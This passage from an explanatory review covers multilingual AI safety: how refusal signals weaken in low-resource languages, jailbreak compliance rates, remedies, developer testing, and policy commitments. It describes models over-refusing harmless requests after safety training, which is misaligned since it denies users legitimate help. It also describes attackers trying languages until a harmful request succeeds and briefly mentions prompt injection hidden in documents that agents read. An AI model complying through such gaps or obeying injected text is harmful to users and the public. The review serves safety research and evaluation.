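Eleven of the 12 combinations kept less than 10% of the signal. The exception was Swahili in Llama. Native speakers also noticed that Llama refused more appropriately in Swahili than in the other African languages. The amount of text doesn't explain the pattern well. Twi kept more of the signal than Hausa in all three models, although Azime and colleagues place Hausa in a higher category of readiness.

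The literal and localised prompts had nearly the same internal representation, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 on a scale where 1 is identical. The researchers take this as a sign that models detect the harmful idea in either form, but that this information doesn't reach whatever produces refusals. In one example that fits this account well, Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

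The similarity figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers calculated both representations by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts in the same language, so some of the similarity comes from the method. The two versions of a prompt also share most of their subject matter, so a model could represent them alike without recognising either as harmful.

Another serious possibility is that the models did not understand the prompts. Native speakers found that models copied Twi prompts back or inserted Bible verses, and some Amharic output was corrupted text. The models split Amharic into many small fragments, which the researchers say probably distorts their measurements. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may handle these languages quite differently.

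### Is the refusal signal shared between languages?

An earlier study, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show the opposite. It translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and found that refusal signals were approximately parallel across them. A signal derived from English, German, Chinese or Thai influenced refusals in all the other languages. If refusal works the same way in every language, it is unclear why LoDNA found so little of it in Hausa.

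The choice of models is unlikely to be the reason, because both teams used small Llama and Qwen2.5 models. The studies differ much more in the languages they tested. "Safety-aligned" in the title means languages in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests, and most of the 14 languages have plenty of text. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language, and its results differed from the rest. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba but at most 29.2% in any other language. When the researchers strengthened the English refusal signal inside Gemma 2 9B, compliance fell to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

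A single exception could be specific to Yoruba, so *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

| Language | Resource class | Original model | English refusal signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7 | 1 |
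| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9 | 41 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0 | 43 |

The Belarusian refusal signal was close to the English one and also influenced refusals in the other languages, though weakly in Bashkir. The signals that Ivanova derived from Bashkir and Tajik were too weak to have a reliable effect in any language, including their own. Ivanova concludes that languages share refusal signals to varying degrees.

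The English signal lowered compliance by 47 points in Bashkir and 49 in Tajik. Ivanova calls this effect limited because compliance stayed above 40%, but falls this large suggest that the refusal mechanism works in these languages once something activates it. The prompts rarely activate it on their own. Ifebi and colleagues similarly conclude from *Minionese* that successful attacks in low-resource languages leave the refusal mechanism intact but don't trigger it. These compliance figures cover only harmful requests, so a model that had started refusing more requests of every kind in Tajik could show the same fall.

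The studies also measure different things. Wang and colleagues changed the signal and observed the effect, which shows whether the mechanism can work in a language. LoDNA measures how much of the signal appears without intervention. The mechanism can work in a language even when prompts in that language fail to activate it. Before calculating each language's signal, Wang and colleagues also discarded harmful prompts that a model showed no tendency to refuse, a filter that LoDNA does not apply. This filter makes the signals cleaner, but it also makes the languages look more alike because it removes the prompts on which safety training failed to carry over.

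Differences in languages and measures are therefore probably enough to reconcile the results. The LoDNA researchers say that they had no moderately resourced, safety-aligned language to use as a control in models of this size. But Wang and colleagues found that models of about this size refuse most harmful requests in German and Thai. A fairly simple experiment that is still missing would apply LoDNA's measure to German prompts. If German kept 60% of the English signal, the low figures for Hausa and Twi would be striking. If German also kept less than 10%, the measure would be a poor guide to safety.

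It is less clear why harmful prompts fail to trigger refusal. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly outside English. In Llama 3.1 8B, a standard score for this separation was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But it was 0.32 in Yoruba, where the model was far less safe, so the score can't explain why safety differed between German and Yoruba. The scores follow safety more closely in Ivanova's larger model: 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, and below 0.1 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. Ivanova, who was not a native speaker of the three languages, checked the machine translations using Russian and some background in Turkish and Farsi, so undetected errors could have made harmful and harmless prompts harder for the model to tell apart.

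### How much bad translation matters

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, from a Stanford team, tries to separate the causes statistically. The researchers sent the MultiJail prompts to 61 model configurations (commercial models with various settings) ten times each, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers. They borrowed their method from educational testing, where statisticians have to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The chance of a safe answer is

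σ(a × [(model's safety + its adjustment for the language) − (prompt's difficulty + language's difficulty + leftover)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, and a reflects how well the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. The "leftover" measures how unexpectedly hard a prompt is in a particular language. Suppose that a is 1, the model's terms add up to 2.0, and the prompt and the language contribute 0.5 and 0.3 to the difficulty. With no leftover, the chance of a safe answer is σ(1.2), or 77%. If the Swahili version of the prompt has a leftover of 1.0, the chance drops to σ(0.2), or 55%.

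Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these leftovers. Good translation still matters, because rare errors can ruin individual prompts while adding little to the overall variation. Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found noticeable problems in 11%, although Deng and colleagues had used human translators. Six of the 50 most extreme leftovers involved severe errors. One prompt about stealing a car had become one about warming it up.

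The 1% also leaves out any effect that is uniform across a language. If the Swahili translations are all slightly worse than the Thai ones, the statistical model includes that effect in the difficulty of Swahili, not in the leftover variation. Nobody rated the Swahili or Javanese translations by hand. The study is good evidence that mistranslation doesn't explain most of the prompt-by-prompt differences in a carefully translated test, but it is much weaker evidence about tests that use unchecked machine translation into Igbo or Twi.

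Native speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme leftovers and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some of these 12 prompts referred to American institutions or slurs, and others sounded less threatening in the target language. Leftovers were larger for physical crimes such as theft than for abstract harms such as discrimination. They were more common in Javanese and Swahili, where 44% and 34% of prompts were harder than expected, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

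A shortage of text or safety data can't explain why some models give harmful answers most often in English. Of the 61 configurations, 22 did so, including all 16 versions of Grok and all four of DeepSeek. Grok's rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, a difference big enough to matter. Correcting for incomprehension changed Grok's rates by less than one percentage point, so incomprehension explains little of the difference. DeepSeek's rates were only around 3%, so its differences between languages can't be large. The researchers offer no firm explanation, but suggest that some companies may aim for a different balance between helpfulness and safety.

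### What safety training costs each language

Safety training can also make a model less useful, and *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tested whether this loss is equal across languages. The study compared four open models with counterparts that lacked the safety behaviour, using harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. GPT-5-mini judged which of the two replies was more helpful, and the study measured how often it preferred the version without safety behaviour. A rate of 50% means that it favoured neither version overall.

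The table shows how many percentage points higher the average cost was across Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese than in English. The last column includes only pairs of similar-length replies, because judges may favour longer ones.

| Model | All pairs | Similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

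The paper says that safety training consistently degrades harmless answers more in other languages than in English, but only Gemma and Qwen2.5 clearly fit this description. Llama showed almost no difference on average, and Qwen3's harmless answers degraded less outside English. This is not good news for Qwen3's users, because its safety training also protected them less outside English, and safeguards that don't activate can't do much harm to harmless answers.

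Many combinations of model and language had what the paper calls a double penalty, with less protection and a greater loss of helpfulness than in English. Outright refusals accounted for most of the lost helpfulness on the prompts closest to the borderline. On the others, models usually answered, but with fewer practical steps or less complete information. An over-refusal test that only counts refusals would miss these less helpful answers.

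Yoon and colleagues also trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy then received 20,000 more ordinary examples in the same mix of languages, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. The judge preferred the copy without safety examples 57.9% of the time in English, but only 41.6% of the time on average in the other languages, where it favored the safety-trained copy. English safety data thus seems to have made the model overcautious mainly in English.

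This is one of the few controlled experiments on how the effects of English safety training spread, though the control is imperfect because the two sets of 20,000 examples differed in language as well as purpose. The five languages in the main comparison also have far more digital text than Twi or Bashkir, so the effect in a truly low-resource language is unknown.

### Training on global and local harms

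Most of these experiments started from English examples. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a model using harmful prompts that Cohere had paid native speakers of eight languages to write. These 7,419 prompts form the Aya Red-teaming dataset. The prompt writers labelled a prompt as a global harm if people anywhere would recognise it as harmful, and as a local harm if understanding it requires knowledge of a culture or its history. One local prompt in Filipino is hostile to the Badjao, an Indigenous people who have been left out of the Philippine education system.

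About a third of the prompts concern local harms, but the share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The variation may reflect differences between the writers as much as differences between the countries, since each writer had to decide what counts as local.

The team selected 100 prompts per language, half of them local, and had a language model write variations on them. The resulting safety examples made up 15% of the training data, and general instructions made up the rest. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya model on this mix in six of the languages. Harmful answers fell by about 55% overall, and by at least 37% in each language. The training didn't seem to make the model less useful. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's 71% of the time, probably in part because the general instructions also taught it to answer better.

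Training only on local harms reduced harmful answers to global prompts by 77.8%, 11.6 points more than training only on global harms. Training on global harms helped less with local ones. A developer who can afford only a few hundred prompts might therefore do better to buy local ones, which translated English tests lack. But the training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the gains may be smaller on prompts from other writers.

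The six training languages were Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, which all have large amounts of text available. Aakanksha and colleagues also collected Filipino and Serbian prompts but did not train the model on them. The experiment is good evidence that safety data written by native speakers works, but it covered only languages where pretraining text is not the main constraint.

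### Which remedies have measured gains

The table brings together the main training methods. Capability means general ability as each team measured it.

| Method | Model | Language | Harmful answers | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated safety examples (*The Language Barrier*) | Llama 2 7B | Five low-resource languages | 80.4% → 70.6% | 4.8 → 5.0 out of 10 |
| Reward gap (Zhao and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Bengali | 49.5% → 12.4% | Knowledge 45.4 → 44.7, mathematics 40.1 → 44.7 |
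| Reward gap | Llama 3.1 8B | Swahili | 37.8% → 10.8% | Same tests as above |
| Native-authored prompts (Aakanksha and colleagues) | Aya 23 8B | Six high-resource languages | Down 55% | New answers preferred 71% of the time |

For low-resource languages, training on the reward gap has the best results here, with only a small loss of capability. The knowledge and mathematics scores are averages over six languages, so a larger loss in one language could go unnoticed. Protecting the model's English representation also seems to matter. Without that step, attack success fell slightly further on average, but scores on a test of multi-turn conversation dropped from 5.25 to 4.86 out of 10.

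MPO could do much more harm by making models refuse harmless requests. The Stanford team had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 MultiJail prompts in English, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using a stolen credit card number. After MPO training, attacks on Llama in Chinese succeeded with three prompts (0.95%). If only a refusal counted as a failed attack, as Zhao and colleagues describe, the model must have refused at least 42 of those 45 prompts. Before training, it had failed to refuse 46 of the 315 prompts even in English, so some of the apparent improvement may be new over-refusal. Running the trained model on the harmless prompts that Yoon and colleagues used would show whether over-refusal had increased.

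Lemofouet and colleagues review several other remedies. Some change only the small part of a model that seems to matter most for safety, and reduce harmful answers with little effect on other abilities. Data quality appears to matter more than quantity. In Hindi, Paul and colleagues matched the results of 200,000 unfiltered training examples with 40,000 carefully filtered ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained open models on refusals from an OpenAI model, ambiguous refusals in the data raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points until the team filtered them out.

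Training on safety data in a related or neighbouring language is another promising option. When Azmi and colleagues trained Sailor2 on safety data in formal Indonesian, it also became much safer in Javanese. A developer might try Russian safety data for Belarusian, or Farsi data for Tajik, though Tajik's different script could limit the benefit.

Adding pretraining text remains the least tested remedy, partly because pretraining is expensive. It also carries a risk. According to Lemofouet and colleagues' review, Upadhayay and Behzadan found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new language can weaken its safeguards even when all the new text is harmless. A team that trains an open model on Wolof would therefore need to retest its refusals in Wolof and in the languages the model already handled.

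## What AI companies and governments test and have promised

Developers' own reports are the main public evidence of which languages they test. In 2025, Yong and colleagues looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena. Of the 24 models whose developers had published a report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but developers reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming for only five.

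This counts models rather than companies, so the five may come from fewer than five developers. Companies may also run tests they don't report. Yong and colleagues credit Meta, Cohere and OpenAI with serious efforts in this area.

They also observe that developers mostly red-team a model in the languages they used to fine-tune it. Its safety training should work best in those languages. But models pick up other languages from stray text in their pretraining data, and they may answer harmful requests in languages nobody has checked.

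### Seven languages for safety, 42 for knowledge

A system card is a report, published with a new model, that describes how the developer tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, names the languages used in several tests. Anthropic ran some tests through the API, the interface that other companies use to build products, without added instructions. It ran others with the standing instructions that the model receives on Anthropic's own site, claude.ai.

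| Test | Languages | API | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests: harmless answers | 7 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Single harmless requests: refusals | 7 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm: appropriate throughout | Not stated | 60% | 94% |
| Global-MMLU: correct answers | 42 | 94.0% | – |
| MILU, a test of knowledge about India: correct answers | 11 | 93.0% | – |

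The seven languages are Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Hindi is the only one that researchers sometimes class as low-resource. Anthropic used MILU to test the model's knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, but it tested the model's answers to single harmful requests in only one of those Indian languages, Hindi.

The safety results are pooled across the seven languages. How much this could hide depends on how close the overall score is to perfect. Suppose that each language supplied a seventh of the prompts. On claude.ai, 0.47% of the answers to harmful requests failed the test. Even if all of these were in one language, the failure rate in that language would be

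7 × 0.47% = 3.3%

so there can't be a large gap between any of the seven languages on claude.ai. The API result leaves much more room for one. The overall failure rate there was 5.33%, which could mean 3% in six languages and

7 × 5.33% − 6 × 3% = 19.3%

in the seventh. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the answers that failed discouraged the harmful act but included too much detail.

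Anthropic explains part of the API result by topic. Its previous release, Claude Opus 5, had scored 96.34%, and most of the decline came from requests about illegal drugs. Anthropic could also break the result down by language just by regrouping the same answers.

The API result matters for speakers of smaller languages because local organisations that offer health or legal chatbots often build them on a large company's API and have to write their own safety instructions. Pooled results can't show whether such instructions work as well in a Hindi conversation as in an English one, and Anthropic's seven languages don't include Bengali or Swahili.

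An average over 42 languages can hide a much lower score in one of them. A model that scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the other would still average 94.0%. But a model can only average that high if it understands most of the 42 languages well, even allowing for the faults in Global-MMLU's machine translations. The 42 include Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Some older models were safer by accident because they didn't understand harmful requests in such languages. A model that understands Yoruba doesn't have that protection, so its safety depends on whether it also refuses harmful requests in Yoruba.

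Anthropic has since upgraded the model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The earlier system card's summary of how Anthropic trains its models describes Claude as multilingual and adds that "output quality varies by language". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in that summary.

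Other developers may test more or fewer languages than Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in text added six days after publication, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The caution concerns OpenAI's alignment tests, but it applies even more strongly to languages in which nobody has looked for failures.

### Tests for weapons and cyberattacks

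Developers also test whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carry out an advanced cyberattack. These tests are especially concentrated in English, according to the Frontier Model Forum's brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026). The Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, also acknowledges that safety training rarely takes place outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages.

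Testing a model only in English can miss two problems. The model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. The test may also underestimate the model's knowledge, because some technical information exists mainly in other languages.

The Forum says it is unclear whether the weaker safety seen outside English comes from the models, from the filters around them, or from both. It therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. The safety results in Anthropic's card cover the model in seven languages, without the extra safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, that the company uses in its products. They therefore don't measure how well those safeguards work in any language.

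For weapons and cyberattacks, the Forum wants tests to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose people working in English complete a difficult technical task 40% of the time using ordinary search engines and books, and 60% of the time with a model. The uplift is 20 points. In a language with few technical websites, they might succeed 10% of the time without the model and 45% with it. The success rate with the model is lower than in English, but the uplift is larger, at 35 points. A developer who measured only the success rate with the model would conclude that the risk was lower in that language. The Forum therefore calls for a separate baseline for each language that reflects what people can find in that language.

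These baselines should also reflect who is likely to use the model. Many African schools teach technical subjects only in English or French, so someone trained in chemistry there can probably read sources in one of those languages and has a higher baseline than a search in their first language would suggest. Someone without that training may depend much more on the model.

The same answer can also be more dangerous in some places than in others because of local conditions. The Forum gives the example of a country with few controls on access to biological materials, where information that is of little use elsewhere could be of real help to an attacker.

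AI agents read web pages and documents while carrying out tasks, and an attacker can hide instructions in that material, a technique called prompt injection. Screening designed mainly for English may miss instructions in another language, even if the agent's user writes only in English.

### Tiers of language coverage

No testing programme can cover more than 7,000 languages in depth, so the Forum suggests dividing them into tiers.

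| Languages | Suggested coverage |
|---|---|
| High-priority languages | Full capability |
| Additional languages | Basic capability |
| Low-resource languages | A minimum safety floor and targeted research funding |

Companies would choose the high-priority languages by number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse a model, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available. The Forum does not name any languages for the tiers or specify what a safety floor would include. Two companies could therefore adopt the system and still test very different languages.

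The criteria can also conflict. Available resources count towards giving a language high priority, but the Forum separately lists low-resource status as a reason to cover a language. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, and armed groups operate in parts of the region where people speak it, but it has little digital text. A company could give Hausa full tests or only the minimum, depending on how it weighs these facts.

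There is a good case for prioritizing widely spoken languages when the aim is to protect ordinary users. Joshi and colleagues sorted languages into six resource classes in 2020. The top three classes contain only 53 languages but have about 5.2 billion of 7.5 billion speakers, or 69%. The lowest class has 2,191 languages, averaging fewer than half a million speakers each. A developer with money for ten more languages would protect far more people by choosing languages the size of Bengali or Indonesian than by choosing ten from the lowest class.

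This reasoning has a weakness if developers count current users instead of speakers. A chatbot that writes poor Wolof will attract few Wolof users, and the low number will then seem like a good reason to leave Wolof out of the tests.

The number of speakers also matters little for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can use translation software to write in any language. The Forum accepts this and recommends covering more languages in jailbreak tests than in other tests. In MultiJail, GPT-4 gave harmful answers outside English at a low rate on average, but it gave a harmful answer to more than a quarter of the requests in at least one language. An attacker can try every language until one works, so leaving even one untested could matter.

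A sensible programme might therefore run cheap refusal tests in as many languages as possible and save the expensive uplift studies for a few. The refusal tests could show which languages need a closer look, though they would not measure how much a model could help an attacker.

### Secrecy and scarce experts

Any safety test in Somali needs people who can write and judge Somali, but for a test of biological weapons knowledge they must also be able to tell whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. The Forum considers native fluency necessary but not sufficient for this work, and it wants experts involved in both designing the test and grading the answers.

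Researchers usually work around a shortage of qualified people by translating an English test. This is much harder when the questions contain details that would help an attacker. Developers increasingly keep such questions private, and every translator, translation service and annotation website that handles them adds to the risk of a leak.

A developer could avoid some of this risk by translating the questions with its own model on its own computers. It would still need someone to check the translations, and that person would have to know the language, understand the science and have permission to see the questions.

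Export controls can rule out otherwise suitable test reviewers. American rules on military and sensitive technology, and similar rules elsewhere, restrict who may see some technical material and in which countries. An American company might find a qualified chemist in Nairobi to check a Swahili test but need legal approval before sending them the questions.

Good coverage also requires more than one test per language. The Forum suggests varying the language, the cultural context and the user's fluency or expertise, because attackers may mix languages or write one badly. Ten languages, two cultural settings and three levels of fluency would produce 60 combinations. Developers would also have to replace questions regularly, because if the English versions leak, the translations can be compromised too.

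The Forum wants more investment in training people with both technical and language skills. It also considers government AI safety institutes natural partners because they can bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities. Singapore's joint exercise in ten languages is a precedent for such cooperation, though it did not measure uplift. Governments may also be able to give vetted experts access to secret material more easily than companies can, at least within their own borders.

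### The New Delhi commitments

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, AI developers made voluntary promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. Sources differ on what the developers promised about languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers recognised that models' multilingual abilities need to improve and that tests are needed for neglected languages and cultures. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear but nonbinding requirement that developers conduct multilingual evaluations.

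The difference matters for judging whether a company has kept its word, since a company can recognise a need without running any tests. Even the firmer version would be easy to satisfy, because neither description mentions a minimum number of languages, a deadline or a duty to publish results. OpenAI was already reporting on a knowledge test in 14 languages in 2024, long before the summit, and a company in that position could keep the promise without doing anything new.

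Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, released about six months after the summit, includes multilingual evaluations, including one designed for India. This alone doesn't show that the commitments had any effect. A better check would compare each signatory's reports from before and after February 2026 for the number of languages in its safety tests and the results published for each. If the main change is another average from a translated knowledge test, the commitments will have done little for speakers of under-represented languages.

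Bhatia and colleagues, who work at research and advocacy organisations in the United States, Europe and India, call the promise a massive step forward but fear it could become a box-checking exercise. Their main concern is the quality of the tests, which companies often translate or adapt from other settings. For example, tuberculosis is common in India but much rarer in most Western countries, so translating a Western health test into an Indian language could leave out questions that Indian patients often ask.

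Critics want tests to match the way people will actually use a system. If a chatbot will give advice on reproductive health in Tagalog, they argue, developers should test it on that subject and account for social and cultural barriers in the Philippines, rather than rely on a good general score in Tagalog. This testing is slower and covers fewer uses at a time, so it could compete for money with the wider language coverage that critics also want.

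Bhatia and colleagues also want evaluators who are independent of the companies. Some developers give outside researchers special access to their models, but choose who gets it. Other researchers may face legal threats for testing a model without permission. Bhatia and colleagues support voluntary protections for researchers who act in good faith, like those some software companies offer people who look for security flaws.

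When companies do their own testing, Bhatia and colleagues want them to publish detailed results regularly and tell the communities they consulted what has improved. The second request addresses a common complaint that companies often consult outside experts late and irregularly, and that those experts may never learn whether their advice changed anything.

### What developers could publish safely

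The need to keep weapons tests secret conflicts with demands for openness mostly over the questions, not the scores. The Forum favours publishing methods and overall results while keeping sensitive questions private. It also recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, type of harm and disagreement between raters, rather than as one total. Although the brief is about weapons and cyberattacks, there is no obvious reason to report results for less dangerous subjects in less detail. Anthropic's pooled results do not meet this standard.

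Publishing a score for every language could show attackers where a model is weakest. This is a reasonable concern for severe risks, and a developer could delay publication until it had fixed the problem. The concern is less convincing for ordinary harmful requests, because academic researchers already publish attack success rates by language and attackers can easily try several languages themselves. Without published results, speakers of a poorly protected language are the least able to find out about the problem.

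### Shared benchmarks and international reports

A shared benchmark can reduce reliance on companies' own tests. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, runs AILuminate, which tests models on 12 types of harm. According to the Forum, AILuminate covers Chinese, English and French, with Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Malay and Tamil planned.

Five of these eight languages are also among Anthropic's seven, which would allow a useful check on the company's results but add little coverage. Tamil would be a valuable addition, because several safety filters missed nearly all the harmful Tamil text in RabakBench. Neither list includes a language native to sub-Saharan Africa, though French is widely used there.

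The Forum notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, describes multilingual safety research as underdeveloped. The review also emphasises the need for tests based on changing, realistic scenarios that work across languages. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists multilingual safety as a shared priority. These documents may influence what governments fund, but they don't oblige any company to test a particular language.

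### What the law requires

Anthropic's compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which set rules for the most capable models. Both sets of rules focus on severe risks, including weapons and cyberattacks. Tests for these risks are especially concentrated in English.

California's law requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and the report must list the languages the model supports. Developers do not have to test the model's safety in each of those languages or publish separate results for them.

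The word "supports" is also ambiguous. A company might list only the languages it has worked on, although its model will answer in many others. Anthropic's description of Claude as typically replying in the user's language is probably closer to what people experience, but a Bengali speaker can't learn from it how much the company has tested Claude in Bengali. A small change to the law could require developers to list the languages used in safety tests next to the supported ones. Developers would not have to run more tests, but the public could see how the two lists differ for every new model.
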